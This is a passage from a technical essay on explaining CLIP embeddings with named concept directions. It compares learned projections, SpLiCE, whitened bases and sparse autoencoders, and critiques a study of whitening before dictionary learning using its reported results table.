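The learned projection keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy except on ImageNet-1k, and it is much faster than the other two concept methods. But the comparison puts SpLiCE at a disadvantage. SpLiCE is run with default settings on a convolutional CLIP model, while Bhalla and colleagues mainly used ViT-B/32. The projection's phrases (4,751 for ImageNet-1k) come from a language model that was given the datasets' class names, apparently including the classes left out of training. SpLiCE has only common single words, which describe bird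 species poorly.

The accuracies also don't show whether the concept names are right. Replacing A with AQ, where Q is any rotation of the concept scores, leaves every image-caption score the same but turns each "concept" into an arbitrary mixture of phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the terms add up to the score, but the terms for these mixtures would add up to it too. Only the requirement that A stay close to Φ links its columns to their names.

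That requirement trades off against accuracy. With very little weight on reproducing CLIP's probabilities, the ImageNet-100 score was 0.358. It rose to 0.682 at the default weight and 0.695 at ten times that, but at a hundred times the default, unrelated concepts appeared among the top explanations. Some unrelated concepts appear even at the usual settings, such as "a pack of dholes" in the explanation for cardinals, which also includes a red crest.

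Whitening suggests a baseline that needs no training. If the phrases span the space, then

A = (ΦΦᵀ)^(-1/2)Φ

gives AAᵀ = I, which reproduces CLIP's scores exactly. By the same argument as for ZCA, it is the closest such matrix to Φ. In effect, it is ZCA whitening of the phrase embeddings without centring. The names might still suffer, as they did when Ozdemir and colleagues put too much weight on matching CLIP, so people would have to check them.

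### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

A whitened basis has at most 512 or 768 axes, while SpLiCE has 10,000 directions and sparse autoencoders commonly have several times as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. These larger dictionaries can therefore give "snow", "ice" and "frost" separate directions without making them perpendicular.

A drawback of having more directions than dimensions is that an embedding no longer has a single description. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, now placed at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, an embedding that contains only the first has inner products of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 with the three. A learned projection gives inner products like these, which may be why "a hammock" appears in the explanation for a picture of the sea. A sparse method can pick out the first concept alone. But the first and third concepts add up to exactly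 the second, so an embedding that contains both looks the same as one that contains only the second. Such coincidences are rarer in 768 dimensions, but they still occur when there are thousands of directions.

SpLiCE uses fixed directions and solves for new weights for each image. A sparse autoencoder learns both the directions and a fast rule for computing the weights, but someone has to name the directions afterwards. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compares five ways of learning such dictionaries of directions on CLIP and three other models, looking for a balance between accurate reconstruction and few active concepts. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains CLIP itself with extra dimensions and no negative values. It reports that banning negative values isn't enough unless the embedding also has many more dimensions.

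Whitened axes, SpLiCE, learned projections and sparse autoencoders don't seem to have all been tested on the same task. The usual measures, reconstruction and zero-shot accuracy, wouldn't suit whitened axes, because a full whitened basis reconstructs every embedding exactly and, with the compensating map for images, leaves CLIP's zero-shot accuracy unchanged whatever the rotation. A useful comparison would allow each method the same number of active concepts per caption, say 20, then measure accuracy and ask people to check the names. This kind of limit revealed the difference between ICA and ZCA in the word-vector test, which kept only ten coordinates per word.

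### Whitening before fitting a dictionary

Another approach is to whiten the data first and then fit a dictionary, so the choice of axes no longer matters much. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested this on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They used PCA whitening with two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The ReLU kind has a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and the Top-K kind keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

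| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of a probe using one direction | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal of one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The most convincing result is the gain in single-direction probing, about 0.055 for both kinds, which suggests that whitening makes individual directions match labelled concepts better. The gains in the last two rows are large only for the ReLU kind, which even with whitening does worse there than the Top-K kind without it. For Top-K, neither change is statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt's headline figure of +372% is the rise from 0.021 to 0.098.

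Another weakness of the ReLU comparison is that whitening changes the scale of the inputs, so the same penalty may leave a different number of directions active. Top-K autoencoders avoid this problem because they fix the number.

It's less clear why whitening helps. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including noisy ones. But they undo the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, so each direction still counts as much as it did originally. The encoder and decoder could absorb the whitening map and its inverse into their weights, so a Top-K autoencoder can represent the same solutions with or without whitening, apart from any limits on the lengths of the dictionary vectors. The difference probably comes from which solution training finds.

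No one seems to have published the same test on CLIP, where the results could differ. SpLiCE centres its embeddings but doesn't whiten them. If it measured its error in the whitened space, 91% of the squared length of a typical ViT-L/14 caption embedding would lie in the weak directions, so 20 words would have to fit mostly those directions. An autoencoder like Sarawatula and Klindt's, which undoes the whitening before measuring the error, would avoid this problem, so it seems better to try first.
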